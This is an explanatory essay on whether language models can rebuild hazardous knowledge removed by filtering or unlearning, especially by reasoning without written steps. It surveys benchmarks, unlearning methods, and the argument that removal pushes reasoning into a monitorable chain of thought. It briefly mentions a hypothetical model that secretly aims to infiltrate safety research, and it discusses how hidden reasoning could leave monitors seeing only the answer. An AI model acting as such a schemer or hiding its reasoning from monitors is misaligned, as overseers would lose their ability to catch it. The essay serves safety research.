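# Can language models rebuild deleted hazardous knowledge by reasoning without written steps?

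## Knowledge removal and reasoning without written steps

Capability removal is any attempt to prevent a language model from having certain knowledge or skills. Developers most want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. They either keep the relevant text out of the training data or alter the trained model so that it loses that knowledge. Both approaches leave nearly all other knowledge and skills in place, because a model without chemistry or programming would be of little use. This raises the question of whether a model can work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows, and in particular whether it can do so without writing down its reasoning.

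Most safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the hazardous knowledge in place. This safeguard is weak because people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can also train the refusal away. Developers therefore turn to removing the knowledge itself. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help much if it is entirely ignorant of the subject. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues make the same case for removing knowledge after training. Both arguments depend on the model staying ignorant. If a capable model can rebuild a missing fact from related ones, removal provides less safety than it seems to, and the shortfall could grow as models get better at reasoning.

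### Facts, layers and forward passes

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the network processes vast amounts of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token a little better. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product, because encoding the name of Stevie Wonder's mother, for example, helps the network predict what comes after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write each such fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). But the network does not store that triplet in a single row, as a database would. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You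 Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in the weights and delete it, which is a large part of why removal is hard.

The network produces each token in one forward pass. It turns every token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result with its own weights. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. After the last layer, the network converts them into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and starts another pass. The weights stay the same throughout. The number of layers limits how many steps a single pass can carry out in sequence.

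A model gets around this limit by writing out its reasoning before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The written steps become part of the text, so the model can read an intermediate result in later passes instead of computing it again. In latent reasoning, the model writes no steps, so it has to find and use intermediate results that exist only in its activations.

### Hops and the bridge entity

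Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives a harmless example: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Each of these two lookups is called a hop. The number 86 is the bridge entity, the unstated result of the first hop that the second hop needs. Yang and colleagues use the phrase "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", in which the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They write such a question as r₂(r₁(e₁)), where e₁ is the song, the relation r₁ (singer) gives the bridge entity, and r₂ (mother) gives the answer.

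With a chain of thought, any model that has learned both facts can easily answer the Tesla question by writing down 86 and then recalling element 86. Answering immediately is harder because the network has to retrieve the age and use it to retrieve the element before it produces the first token of the reply. Greenblatt required the reply to be the bare answer and counted it as wrong if it included an introductory phrase. Recent models still answered a fair share of two-hop questions correctly. In some of the tests, Greenblatt added filler tokens after the question, which are contentless text such as a count from 1 to 300. These give the network extra positions at which to compute, but no extra layers. Greenblatt still counts the result as a single forward pass because the added text is fixed and irrelevant to the answer.

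A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without combining the facts, by using a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often in training that it can answer without working out the year. One way to prevent such shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts that it cannot have seen before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

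Two more terms appear in discussions of the newest systems, such as *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026), an informal test of an OpenAI model. A no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing output, which gives it more sequential steps without more weights. Subramani suspects that this design is especially good for hidden reasoning, perhaps because each pass through the early layers is another chance to retrieve a fact.

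### Filtering and unlearning

Data filtering means leaving selected text out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. The developer decides which knowledge should go (the forget domain) and which should stay (the retain domain), and software sorts the text accordingly. EleutherAI checked more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 terms typical of the forget domain. In the fuller version of the procedure, a small classifier then reviewed every document that contained two or more of the terms. The sorting added less than 1% to the computation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove single tokens and keep the rest of the document, because models learn a surprising amount from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. According to Rathi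 and Radford, most leading laboratories do at least some basic filtering. In their own tests and EleutherAI's, filtering sharply reduced what models knew of the forget domain.

Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses selected knowledge. The surest way to erase the influence of some text would be to train a new model without it, but for today's models this is often prohibitively expensive, so most methods adjust the existing weights. Gradient ascent, the crudest of them, runs training in reverse on the forget text: it makes the model worse at predicting that text, and tends to damage unrelated abilities along the way. Li and colleagues instead balance two aims in one quantity, which the training procedure tries to make as small as possible:

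L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their usual values. The second penalises any change in the activations on harmless text, and α sets the weight of that penalty. The method still doesn't fully separate hazardous from harmless knowledge. In the paper's tests, it preserved knowledge of college biology but removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

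### Why researchers test on stand-ins

Because a public exam on how to make weapons would itself be hazardous, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of questions on the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists flagged sensitive questions for deletion, and two additional experts checked every biology and chemistry question. The team held back 122 biology questions as sensitive and used them as a private test. Models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track hazardous knowledge.

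Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a score near that level suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that it may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. They counted the letter the model rated most likely as its answer, which leaves no room for written reasoning. A low score on that test therefore shows that the model cannot give the answer immediately, but not whether it could work out the answer in writing.

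Other researchers remove ordinary knowledge. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they made medicine the forget domain and kept biology in the retain domain. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* (2026) also uses medicine, in models of up to about a billion parameters, and warns that the results may not carry over to hazardous capabilities or larger models. Medicine may be easier or harder to rebuild from biology than weapons knowledge is from ordinary chemistry, and experiments on medicine cannot settle which.

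### How removed knowledge can reappear

If a model outputs a fact that its developer had removed, the developer needs to know where the fact came from, because each possible source requires a different repair.

A model may have residual memory, meaning that supposedly removed knowledge is still stored in its weights because the removal was incomplete. This happens with filtering when the filter misses some documents, and it seems to be common with unlearning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) concludes that many unlearning methods mask a capability and leave the underlying patterns largely untouched. It cites studies in which supposedly forgotten knowledge returned after a little further training on harmless, unrelated text. That text can hardly have taught the model the missing facts, so they must still have been in the weights. Better removal would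 fix this, at least in principle.

Someone may also have supplied the information from outside, in the prompt or through a search tool. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has perfectly forgotten tigers. It still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", since it needs the last two for zebras. If a user describes a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. EleutherAI found much the same in practice. Its filtered models did far better on questions about the removed subject when the prompt included the relevant passage. Changing the weights cannot prevent this, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

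In recomposition, the model works out the removed item from other knowledge it kept, without needing a leftover trace of the item or help from the user. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley from Harry Potter are siblings, but may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses invented families. In one example, the deleted fact "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" still follows from the remaining facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

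Wu and colleagues also define precisely what follows from a set of facts. Given a set of facts K and a set of rules R, the deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that can be derived from it by applying the rules repeatedly. One rule might be that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. They count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it is outside the closure of the facts that remain. If the model has lost the fact itself but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

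Hazardous abilities are less clearly structured than family trees. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together. They argue that a model could rebuild a harmful capability from individually harmless pieces. In that case, deleting the target more thoroughly does not help. The developer would also have to delete some of the supporting knowledge, which people want the model to have.

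From here on, the discussion concerns recomposition, which can be written or hidden. In the Weasley case, a model might write out who the parents are and then draw the conclusion, so that anyone reading the chain of thought can see the reasoning. Or it might answer "siblings" directly, having made the connection in its activations. From the outside, this hidden recomposition looks exactly like residual memory. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to control what the model originally learned or look inside the network while it answers.

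## Three views on whether removal lasts

Researchers who agree that recomposition is possible in principle still draw different conclusions about removal. Some think it will fail in the long run, because a model that reasons well enough won't need the deleted text. Others expect removal to last if it happens before the model learns the material. A third view is that developers should remove the knowledge even if models can rebuild it, because they will do so in written text that somebody can read. These views don't divide researchers into fixed camps. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, for example, co-wrote both the survey by Barez and colleagues, which stresses the limits of unlearning, and EleutherAI's case for filtering.

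### Removal cannot outlast reasoning

Unlearning began as a privacy tool. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained without that data. A developer worried about weapons instead wants the model to lack a certain capability, whichever texts it came from. Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model can meet the privacy standard perfectly and still fail the safety one.

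To show this, they treat knowledge as a small formal system. Axioms are the smallest units of knowledge, and theorems are concepts built from them. Their toy world has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three theorems:

cat = ear + eye + tail

tiger = cat + big + striped

zebra = big + striped + gallops

Suppose the developer forbids tigers and removes the concept completely. All six axioms remain. The developer can't delete "big" and "striped" without damaging what the model has learned about zebras, or delete the remaining parts without losing cats, which aren't forbidden. A better unlearning method would not help, because at best it would produce a model equivalent to one trained without any data on tigers, and that model would still have the concepts of cats, size and stripes. The argument therefore applies to data filtering as much as to unlearning.

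In the example, though, the rule that a big striped cat is a tiger is itself knowledge about tigers, so perfect removal deletes it too. The remaining knowledge is enough to describe a tiger, but it doesn't imply that such an animal exists. In the scenario that Shumailov and colleagues have in mind, a user supplies the missing definition. But in the invented families of Wu, Yadav and colleagues, the rule connecting husbands, fathers and children is general, and the model keeps it, so the deleted fact follows without a user's help.

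A hazardous subject could resemble either case. In Shumailov and colleagues' chemistry example, the model can derive the forbidden item if it reasons well and has kept enough chemistry. They add that it is hard to foresee what a model will be able to infer from a body of harmless knowledge. This makes it hard for a developer to decide what else to delete.

In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model assembles a security exploit from basic programming concepts without a user's help. They also warn that a model that has lost one route to a result may find another. They therefore want developers to test whether a model can reconstruct an ability indirectly, as well as whether it repeats the deleted content. Their paper surveys open problems, so it makes such reconstruction plausible but does not measure how often it happens.

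The full view, that removal cannot outlast reasoning, needs four premises:

1. The removed knowledge follows from knowledge that the developer keeps.
2. The developer cannot delete the supporting knowledge too without losing abilities that people want.
3. The model can find the relevant pieces and combine them by itself.
4. Models get better at this as they become more capable.

The fourth has support from Roger (2024), who defends removal in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. Roger lists rediscovery among the things removal cannot prevent and expects the problem to grow as AI systems become more powerful.

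### Knowledge that was never there

Supporters of filtering want to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge, rather than train it to hide that knowledge later. EleutherAI started from the hypothesis that attackers would find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour out of a model that had been unable to learn the relevant knowledge. Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, gives it capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly makes those capabilities usable. They say that once a capability is in the base model, it is extremely hard to remove.

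One experiment isolates this difference well. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a post by a member of the team that ran it, describes the steps:

- The team trained a reference model on both wanted and unwanted material, and an "oracle" on the wanted material alone.
- They trained the reference model to copy the oracle's outputs, and did the same with a new network that had random weights. Both copies ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle.
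- They then trained all three on the unwanted material and compared how fast each one learned it.

The former reference model recovered the unwanted ability quickly, while the oracle and the new network learned it slowly, at roughly the same rate. Since the three had behaved alike beforehand, the advantage must have come from structure left in the reference model's weights. According to the post, the same weights support many behaviours at once instead of being divided by capability, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of what supports it. There is no reason to expect that to take little compute.

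This is good evidence about residual memory, but it doesn't show whether the oracle could have reasoned its way to the missing material. Defenders of filtering need a second argument for that, based on how much material is missing.

In the tiger example, the model lacks one concept but has all of its parts. Filtering out a whole field removes far more. Rathi and Radford, for example, tried to remove medicine as a whole rather than a chosen list of medical facts. A model missing only the usual dose of one drug might estimate it from similar drugs, but a model that has read no medicine doesn't know about those drugs either. It would have to reconstruct one missing fact to reach the next, and an early mistake would carry over into every fact inferred from it. Many medical facts were also discovered through experiments and are hard to work out by reasoning alone.

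In a related judgement, Roger considers knowledge of biology, particularly virology, very hard to rediscover from scratch, so removing it should help even against systems that are very good at reasoning without written steps. Roger extends the point to some skills, such as recursion, a basic programming technique in which a function calls itself. Roger doubted that 2024 models could reinvent it if they had never seen it, especially without writing out their reasoning. This was a guess, and it may not hold for current models.

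EleutherAI offers a reason why filtering should work for knowledge in particular. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to attack. EleutherAI suspects that this happens with propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise information to show them. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small subset of documents. If a filter catches those documents, the model has nowhere else to learn the facts. EleutherAI's hypothesis assumes that the model can't infer the facts from the documents that remain.

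The filter may also miss passages that contribute to the unwanted capability without mentioning the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford point out that their filter selects text related to the subject, whereas the ideal filter would select the text that builds the capability. These two sets of text overlap heavily but not completely.

The claim about scale comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models of increasing size and found that filtering became more effective, as measured against unfiltered models of the same size. A larger filtered model may still predict medical text better than a smaller filtered one, but it improves more slowly with size than an unfiltered model does.

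Scale also makes strict filters more practical. A strict filter discards a lot of harmless text along with the unwanted text, but a large model can learn more from what is left. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might also learn the forbidden subject from the few samples that slip through, in which case filtering would become more effective up to some model size and less effective after it. EleutherAI trained models of only one size and left the scaling trend to future work. Roger adds that experiments on small models don't fully predict what a large one will do, so the developer has to get the filter right on the first big training run.

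The premises of this view are:

5. A model that never learned a subject has no residual memory of it to recover.
6. Knowledge of the subject comes from a small share of the training text, and a filter can find nearly all of it.
7. Filtering removes so many connected facts at once that the remaining knowledge does not imply them.
8. The advantage of filtering lasts, or grows, as models get larger.

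Premise 7 flatly contradicts premise 1. The others could all be true together with the first view's premises, at least for some subjects.

### Removal forces the reasoning into the open

The third view appeared in a short exchange of comments on *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a research agenda for removing capabilities that models don't need, by Stephen Casper, who posts on the forum LessWrong as scasper. One reader, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, agreed that the subject was neglected and hoped that a machine unlearning contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, would help.

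Another commenter, aog, thought the contest addressed the wrong problem. Entrants had to take a model that guesses people's ages from photographs and make it forget particular ones. If hazardous knowledge came from particular items like these, aog wrote, a developer could perhaps just leave them out of the training data. The harder case is knowledge that a model can synthesise from many individually harmless items, such as ordinary textbooks on biology and computer science.

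Cirstea agreed, and replied that removing the identifiable items could still help because it might force the model to reason more explicitly, for instance in a chain of thought, which could be easier to monitor. Cirstea also pointed to theoretical papers on why networks need a chain of thought for certain types of problem.

The reply is consistent with much of the first view, since it leaves open that the model may recover the deleted knowledge. The aim is only that the model should need written steps to do so. A person or program reading those steps could then intervene before the model reaches the answer. The theoretical papers give a reason to expect written steps, because a long enough derivation won't fit inside a single forward pass.

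Roger made the same idea more precise by dividing information into two kinds. The first, which includes virology and most facts about an AI system's own situation, is very hard to rediscover. Given enough thinking time, a model could probably rediscover the second, which includes known classes of software vulnerability, known persuasion strategies and ideas about how a misaligned AI might gain power. Roger argues that removing this second kind is still very likely to help, as long as developers do at least basic monitoring of the chain of thought and models keep working roughly as they do now. Roger expects removal to be useful when AI systems first become both very dangerous and very useful, but not against radically superintelligent ones.

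*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* applies the idea to a model that secretly aims to infiltrate safety research. The model can do less damage if it doesn't know where researchers hold their discussions or what their test environments look like. It may still work these details out, but the author expects overseers to notice this more easily, as long as models keep writing their reasoning in ordinary language.

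Rathi and Radford offer the third view as a fallback. They write that even if filtering weakened at large scale, advanced models would have to reason at length in a chain of thought about tasks in the removed field. That would give misuse classifiers, which screen a model's traffic for dangerous requests, much more evidence than the request alone. A user who disguised the purpose of a question would also need the model's written reasoning not to reveal it.

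Cirstea, Roger, the post on distillation, and Rathi and Radford each make the claim in about a sentence, and none of them tests it. The claim is plausible, but it deserves less confidence than its appearance in four sources might suggest.

It rests on three premises:

9. Rebuilding the removed knowledge takes more steps than the model can carry out in its activations, so it has to write some of them down.
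10. What the model writes gives a true picture of what it is working out.
11. Somebody monitors the text and can stop the model.

Premise 11 limits the view to models that a company runs on its own servers. EleutherAI focuses mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run unmonitored. If such a model wrote out every step of a dangerous derivation, the only reader might be the person who asked for it, so removal has to work without monitoring.

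### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

- Does the removed knowledge follow from what remains? If it doesn't, better reasoning won't bring it back, and the second view is right even about very capable models. The answer probably varies by subject. Gabe M, another commenter on the post by scasper, thought that knowledge of biological weapons might be a small cluster, cleanly separable from the rest of expert biology, but added that this depends on how far general knowledge serves both good and harmful ends.

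- Do models combine facts that they learned separately? A fact can follow from what a model knows without the model ever drawing the conclusion. Premise 3 requires the model to do so unprompted, from facts that may have come from quite different documents.

- Is that ability growing? If it is stuck at two easy steps, a developer can plan around it. If it improves with each generation, then a removal that works on today's model tells the developer little about the next one.

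- Does removal hold at scale? This is partly separate from reasoning. A larger model might recover a subject by learning more from the scraps that a filter missed, without inferring anything. Premises 5, 6 and 8 all bear on this.

- Does it matter whether the reasoning is hidden? On the first view it matters little, since the knowledge comes back either way. For the third view it is decisive. If models must write the steps down, removal is worth its cost even where premises 1 to 4 are true. If they can do the same work in their activations, a monitor sees only the finished answer, just as it would if the developer had removed nothing.

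## Is the removed knowledge implied by what remains?

For most subjects, nobody can tell by inspection whether the remaining knowledge implies what was removed, because nobody has a complete list of what a large model knows or of the inferences that connect it. Wu and colleagues invented a small world in which both lists exist, so a researcher can calculate whether a deleted fact still follows from the rest, and how much else must be deleted before it no longer does.

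### How many facts have to go

Wu and colleagues' test for deep unlearning is whether the deleted fact lies outside the deductive closure of what remains. Let K be everything the model knows, R the rules of inference, U the set of facts that the developer removes, and K∖U what is left. The condition for a target fact k is then

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

A developer could meet this condition trivially by deleting all of K, so the useful notion is a minimal deep unlearning set. This is a set U that meets the condition, but restoring any one of its facts makes k derivable again.

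The Ross family from the earlier example, with a daughter added, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a model knows six facts:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
3. Camila's husband is Xavier.
4. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
5. Wyatt's sister is Nora.
6. Nora's mother is Camila.

Suppose also that three rules hold:

- If Y's mother is X, then X's child is Y.
- If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.
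- If Y's sister is W and W's mother is X, then X's child is Y.

The developer wants to remove fact 1. Deleting it alone achieves little, because it is still implied by fact 2, by facts 3 and 4 together, and by facts 5 and 6 together. To block all three routes, the developer also has to delete fact 2, either 3 or 4, and either 5 or 6, so removing one fact means deleting four of the six. There are four ways to choose these deletions, and each removes different knowledge. For example, one makes the model forget a marriage, while another keeps the marriage but makes the model forget who Wyatt's father is.

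Adding five more daughters, each with the same two facts as Nora, would raise the minimum from 4 deletions to 9 and the number of minimal sets from 4 to 128.

Even this example understates the difficulty, because nothing in it implies the supporting facts. In a fuller family tree, deleting fact 4 doesn't help if the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt, because another rule derives fact 4 from that. Wu and colleagues' algorithm therefore works backwards from the target. It finds every application of a rule that would produce the target, deletes at least one fact that each application needs, and then treats every deleted fact as a new target. Once no derivation is left, it restores each deleted fact that it can without making the original target derivable.

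### What it costs to remove one fact

The invented world has 100 people in four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules. The team had considered using a real database but found it too patchy. Some entries recorded that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. For more than half of the target facts, the algorithm found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to delete. Removing a single fact so that it can't be deduced from what remains can take more than ten deletions.

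Wu and colleagues trained four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on this world until they had memorised it. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with gradient ascent and with three other methods:

- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the target less likely, as gradient ascent does, but limits how far the model can drift from its original state.
- The task vector method trains a copy until it overfits the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
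- "Who's Harry Potter", named after the books on which its inventors tested it, uses a similar overfitted copy to adjust the probabilities of the next token.

The team scored each attempt on two measures. Recall is the share of facts the model has lost from a minimal set, using the minimal set with the largest share lost. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. Every method has a setting that controls how aggressive it is, and a more aggressive setting can raise recall but lower accuracy.

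No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. Gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did best, with an accuracy of 0.77 at a recall of 0.8. The developer would lose nearly a quarter of the other facts to remove most of the support for one. "Who's Harry Potter" did far worse, with accuracies between 0.07 and 0.21. Even a recall of 0.8 isn't success, because the target still follows if the model keeps at least one fact from every minimal set.

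Superficial removal reduced accuracy much less. Gradient ascent could delete the target itself without a significant loss of accuracy, so most of the loss came from deleting the supporting facts. The damage also mainly affected knowledge similar to what was deleted. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. That pattern is worrying for a developer who wants to remove part of chemistry and keep the rest, although it comes from small models that had only just learned the facts.

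These scores measure which facts remain. They don't show that a model would recognize that those facts imply the deleted one, which is a separate ability.

### Questions that run through the deleted fact

Other benchmarks ask the model indirect questions after unlearning. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) used real facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. For example, they made a model forget who runs Tesla and then asked for the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. The questions required chaining two to four facts, and in most cases the team had deleted one of them.

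Used alone, the unlearning methods badly damaged both models, which also lost the facts they were supposed to keep. Extra training on the retained facts kept the models usable, but they could still answer most of the indirect, multi-hop questions. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO with this extra training cut accuracy on the deleted facts from 99.2% to 66.8%, but on the multi-hop questions only from 98.1% to 90.0%. On Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 89.1% to 36.6%, while accuracy on the multi-hop questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%.

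Correct answers to the Tesla question don't show that the models reasoned their way around the deletion. In the Ross family, the kept facts imply the deleted fact, whereas the Tesla question requires the deleted fact to reach the answer. A model that has really lost the fact of who runs Tesla can't use it to find where that person was born. If the model answers correctly, it either still has the fact in some form, has found another route to it, or is using a shortcut.

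Residual memory is an obvious possible explanation for Llama's results, since the model still gave two thirds of the supposedly deleted facts when asked directly. Shortcuts also led to correct answers. One question asked for the continent of a country linked to the French rugby club Castres Olympique. Before any unlearning, the model wrongly identified the country as the United Kingdom instead of France, but still correctly answered Europe.

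Choi and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the weights. A separate model splits each question into simpler ones, and the model from before unlearning answers them. The system then checks how probable each answer is under the unlearned model, and declines to reply if any answer is too improbable. This reduced accuracy on the multi-hop questions to between 7% and 11%, but it also reduced accuracy on questions the system should have answered. With gradient ascent on Llama, for instance, accuracy on those fell from 93.0% to 80.5%.

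The remedy is an output filter, and it works only where the developer controls the whole system. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge is still in the weights and that a determined attacker might extract it. They were wary of training out the multi-hop knowledge, because all knowledge might be connected through enough hops, and nobody knows how many hops a developer should remove.

In August 2026, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, extended this kind of test from simple chains to six types of inference. They applied six unlearning methods to three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, with questions based on Wikidata and on the Harry Potter books. Their main measure is

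forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

A score of 100% means the model can no longer answer any of the questions, and 0% means unlearning made no difference. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three of the methods. RMU is Li and colleagues' unlearning method.

| Type of question | What the model has to do | Gradient ascent | Task vector | RMU |
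|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall the fact | 72.0% | 59.0% | 22.0% |
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follow a chain from A to B to C | 82.8% | 63.5% | 33.0% |
| Modus ponens | Apply a general rule to one case | 76.7% | 52.7% | 6.8% |
| Modus tollens | Reason back from a false consequence to a false premise | 88.6% | 27.6% | 10.6% |
| Leibniz's law | Carry a property over to another name for the same thing | 69.1% | 39.8% | 81.6% |
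| Conjunctive composition | Find what satisfies several conditions at once | 74.7% | 69.4% | 87.9% |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Rule out the other candidates | 33.3% | 34.9% | 81.3% |

Indirect questions sometimes reveal less of the removed knowledge than direct ones. Gradient ascent suppressed four of the six types of indirect question better than it suppressed direct questions, but did badly when the model could work by elimination. RMU did well on elimination but poorly on general rules. The task vector method had a forget quality of 63.5% on chains but 27.6% on backward reasoning, so a developer who tested it only with chains would miss the lower score. In some cases the score was negative, meaning that the model answered better after unlearning than before.

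Qian and colleagues suspect that the methods suppress direct recall but leave a network of related knowledge from which models reconstruct the deleted facts. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, for the same reason as with the Tesla question. One of their examples asks on which continent a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship, where the missing step is that he was a citizen of France. The question tests whether the model can still use that fact, not whether it can rebuild it. Just storing the weights at lower precision also brought back about 86% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed on Llama, which means that much of that knowledge was never removed.

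Their comparison with general ability better shows how much removal harms a model. PALU, a method that mainly alters the opening tokens of an answer, reached a forget quality of 93.0% on the Wikidata questions with Llama and held up well against attempts to recover the answers, but it halved the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. RMU kept 99.2% of that score but removed much less knowledge. A developer can evidently make removed knowledge harder to infer by damaging the model's general reasoning, but few people would want the resulting model.

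### Deleting everything that leads to a result

A cleaner test would remove a result together with everything that leads to it, then check whether the model can find it again. Yang (2025) proposes this test in *Unlearning as Ablation* to find out whether language models can make scientific discoveries or only recombine what they have read. The proposal's purpose is unrelated to safety.

The experiment starts with a known result T, such as a theorem or an algorithm. The experimenter removes T along with what Yang calls its forget-closure, F(T). This contains every statement, proof or program that expresses T, all paraphrases and equivalent formulations, intermediate results that entail T, and multi-step chains of reasoning that lead to it. The model then receives a set of permitted axioms and tools and has to derive T again. If T is a theorem, a proof assistant such as Lean checks the result.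 If T is an algorithm, a hidden set of automated tests does.

A deductive closure contains everything that follows from a set of known facts, whereas a forget-closure contains one result and the facts that help to derive it. A forget-closure is larger than a minimal deep unlearning set. In the Ross family, deleting four facts is enough to make the target underivable, but all six facts are in its forget-closure, because each either states the target or helps to derive it.

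The forget-closure has to leave out the axioms, though, because nobody could derive the theorem without them. The theorem therefore still follows from what remains, and by Wu and colleagues' definition the model has not deeply unlearned it. The same is true of every theorem, including those that took centuries to prove. Deductive closure doesn't distinguish a one-step inference about a family from a proof of several hundred pages. The difference matters to a developer, because a model might make the inference easily and never find the proof. Yang's experiment could measure that difference.

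Deciding what to delete is harder than the definition suggests. One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text without going back over letters it has already read. It does this with a table called the prefix function, which records where the beginning of the word recurs inside the word. Yang would delete the algorithm and all prerequisite explanations, but also suggests that the model might rediscover it by reasoning about prefix functions. If the model still knows what a prefix function is, it already has most of the answer.

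Yang's paper proposes an experiment but does not run it. Anyone who does will depend on the same unlearning methods that did poorly for Wu, Choi, Qian and their colleagues. If the model succeeds, it may have remembered the result, and if it fails, the unlearning may have damaged its ability to reason. Yang would look for traces of the deleted material and test unrelated skills, which should catch the more obvious cases of both problems. Training a model from scratch without the forget-closure would be more convincing, but far more expensive.

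### Knowledge that no rule delivers

Mathematics is an extreme case because so much of it follows from a few axioms. Software is fairly close, since what a program does follows from its code and the rules of the programming language. In most other subjects, facts imply less about one another, and even family relationships are less strict than the benchmark suggests. The rule about husbands and fathers fails if Xavier had Wyatt with an earlier partner. Two of the rules printed in Wu and colleagues' paper contain a worse error, treating a person's son-in-law or daughter-in-law as that person's child.

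Benchmark designers know that chaining some kinds of facts can lead to false conclusions. *GONE* (2026) takes facts from both Wikidata and ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, such as what things are used for or can do. People use newspapers to light fires and fires to cook, but nobody would say that they cook with newspapers. Because such chains are unreliable, the paper reports its main figures on multi-hop leakage for Wikidata alone. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the figures describe the kind of knowledge for which inference works best. Qian and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark covers only explicit facts.

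A lot of practical expertise doesn't follow from stored facts in this way. In high-altitude baking, for example, basic physics implies that a cake will rise faster and that water will boil at a lower temperature, but not exactly how much less baking powder a particular recipe needs. Somebody had to bake the cake several times and write down what worked. That baker also knows which plausible adjustments make the cake collapse, and can tell by the feel of the batter when to stop mixing. This feel for the batter is often called tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words.

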